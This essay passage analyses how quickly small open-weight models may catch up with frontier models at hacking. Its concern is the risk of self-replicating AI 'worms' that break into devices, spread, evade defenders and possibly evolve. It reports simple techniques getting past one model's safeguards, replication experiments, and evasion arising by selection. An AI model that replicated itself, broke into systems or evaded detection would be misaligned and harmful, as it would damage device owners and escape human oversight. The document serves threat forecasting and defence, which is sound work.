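GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with skills similar to Mythos Preview's, arrived about five months after it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that both models are strong at building complete attacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's maker, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is only slightly longer.

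Even a single model's lag varies by skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of writing exploits. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. This supports Derelict's point that a specialised model can excel at one skill without matching frontier models overall. However, GLM-5.3 is not small, and finding a flaw is only part of a break-in.

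Many repairs take longer than the four to seven months AISI measured. Of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May 2026, at least 967 still had no known fix on 2 November, more than five months later. Maintainers probably rejected some of those reports, but the count leaves out the time users take to install a fix.

Z.ai later released GLM-5.3-flash. The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* described this as a sign that Project Glasswing was running out of time, since anyone could now get a cheap model capable of dangerous hacking. According to the post, frontier models can find and repair the flaws quickly enough, and the remaining difficulty is getting the fixes installed.

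### How far behind single-GPU models are

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer GPU matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. The finding is more than a year old and is not specific to hacking.

Palisade's experiment gives a rough estimate of how far small models lag behind frontier models at breaking in and replicating. Anthropic's frontier models went from 6 to 81 per cent on that test within 12 months, ending with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Qwen 3.6-27B scored 33 per cent in the study, published in May, so it was somewhere between 3 and 15 months behind Anthropic's models. It had almost no lag behind GPT-5.4, which had the same score, so this test alone cannot establish the size of the lag.

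In Anthropic's forecast, Zhou and Freeman expect models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 on their replication tests by the end of 2026, about six months after GLM-5.2 came out. If GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, small models would be 10 to 13 months behind. That agrees with Epoch AI's figure, but the sum combines gaps in two different skills, because AISI's four to seven months is for hacking and Anthropic's six months is for spreading without having to break in.

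A worm's harness could shorten the lag. One commenter on the LessWrong reply estimates that a specialised harness advances a model by about six months. A small model in such a harness might then be only six months behind a frontier model without one. Defenders can use harnesses too, which would restore most of the lag.

### How firm Anthropic's forecast is

Zhou and Freeman made their forecast by measuring how quickly small open-weight models had improved and assuming that pace would continue. The Dispute Index notes that they call the result a rough estimate.

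The success rate that a small model would need to match is uncertain. GLM-5.2 reached every machine in four of five trials, but with so few trials its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. A small model could match the observed score by luck, or fall short of it despite being as capable as GLM-5.2.

Progress on replication may also be uneven. If replication takes five steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 80 to 90 per cent, its success rate on the full sequence rises from 33 to 59 per cent. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in replication, and the date of that jump is hard to predict from past results.

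A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to run on the hijacked devices and get past their logins. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after" small models reach this level.

### What could keep small models behind

Frontier models are improving too, and the faster they improve, the further behind a model with a given lag will be in ability. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports on models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 12 months behind the frontier can handle tasks only about one-tenth as long as frontier models can. On Lyptus's hacking tasks, where the doubling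 time was 5.7 months, it could handle tasks about one-quarter as long.

The gap in ability can therefore grow while the lag gets shorter. A ten-month lag amounts to a 3.4-fold gap if horizons double every 5.7 months, but a seven-month lag amounts to a 3.8-fold gap if they double every 3.6 months.

A large gap in ability between frontier and small models helps defenders most when they face the worm directly, for example when a frontier model has to find it on a network and remove it. The gap helps less when the owner of a vulnerable system is waiting for a fix. If small models remain 12 months behind, the owner has 12 months to get the fix, however much frontier models improve in that time. Faster frontier progress could even delay patches by generating more vulnerability reports than maintainers can handle.

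Owners would gain time if the frontier accelerated and small models did not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR report from November, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If small models improved at half the speed of the frontier, their lag would grow by six months every year. AISI's figures for large open-weight models show the opposite trend, although they do not cover models as recent as those in METR's report.

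Developers can also hold back their models' hacking skills. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it eliminated only about one-sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor (9.5 of 57.5 points). The rest of the improvement probably came from better programming and reasoning, or from attack material that Moonshot missed. Removing attack material therefore seems to slow the spread of hacking skills but not stop it.

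Moonshot did not have to give up general performance to do this. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Other developers could follow Moonshot's example, but an attacker can choose any available model. As long as one developer trains a capable open-weight model for security work, as Z.ai did, restraint by the others does little to lengthen the lag.

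### Whether worms could improve by themselves

These estimates assume that a worm's model improves only when a developer releases a better one. Derelict raises the possibility of worms that change as they spread. According to Derelict, the Toronto preprint covers only "static agents", but if worms could change, defenders would be in an arms race with a population of worms that adapts in a narrow set of skills. A biological virus is dangerous in the same way, because it only has to be good at infecting and spreading.

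Another LessWrong user compares the situation to antibiotic resistance. Soil bacteria carried resistance genes long before modern medicine, but resistance became widespread only after heavy antibiotic use killed the bacteria that lacked them. On this view, the absence of such worms today is not very reassuring, because the conditions that favour them may not have arrived yet.

The LessWrong reply accepts that some models will probably run on inefficient stolen hardware, but predicts that this hardware will be too weak for them to train or improve at a pace relevant to the frontier. It therefore argues that such worms would not find new zero-days and could do only limited harm.

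The reply is persuasive about training. Even a network as large as Kimwolf would have little computing power, and home internet connections would make it hard for the devices to work together. Evolution without training would also be slow. If each copy takes a day or more to make, a worm can go through at most a few hundred generations in a year, while some bacteria go through dozens in a day. Over the same year, frontier models' time horizons would grow about tenfold if METR's trend continued. Selection also needs inherited differences, and exact copies of a model have none.

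Extra computing time can partly make up for a weaker model. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on Lyptus's hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million. If time horizons double every 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress. But this was a frontier model, and weaker ones may run out of useful ideas sooner, as Opus 4.6 did in *ExploitGym*. Cheap devices would also be far too slow, since Anthropic's 15 TV boxes would need almost ten months to generate ten million tokens.

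Worms could still improve in ways that need little computing power. In Anthropic's experiments, small models installed a model more reliably when earlier copies had left them notes, so later generations improved without training. That improvement was in installation, though, and it is limited because the success rate of a single step cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Evasion may be the easiest skill to evolve. If copies behave differently and defenders remove the conspicuous ones first, the quieter ones will make up a growing share of those left, even if no copy becomes more capable. The reply's point about computing power does not answer this. However, nobody has tested this effect with an AI worm, and defenders would change their methods as the worm evolved.

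Another commenter under the reply argues that an evolving swarm would follow only local incentives, making it almost incapable of long-term, coordinated scheming. This casts doubt on whether such worms could threaten humanity's survival, but not on whether they could spread.

Derelict adds that worms may not have to get much better. This is true for devices that never receive updates, which a worm can attack with the skills it already has. Against a cloud service that installs fixes within a month, a worm would have to close nearly the whole 12-month lag, and hijacked household devices have too little computing power for that. Gradual improvement would matter most for machines that are patched after about 12 months, because a worm that shortened the lag by even a month or two could attack them before they were patched.
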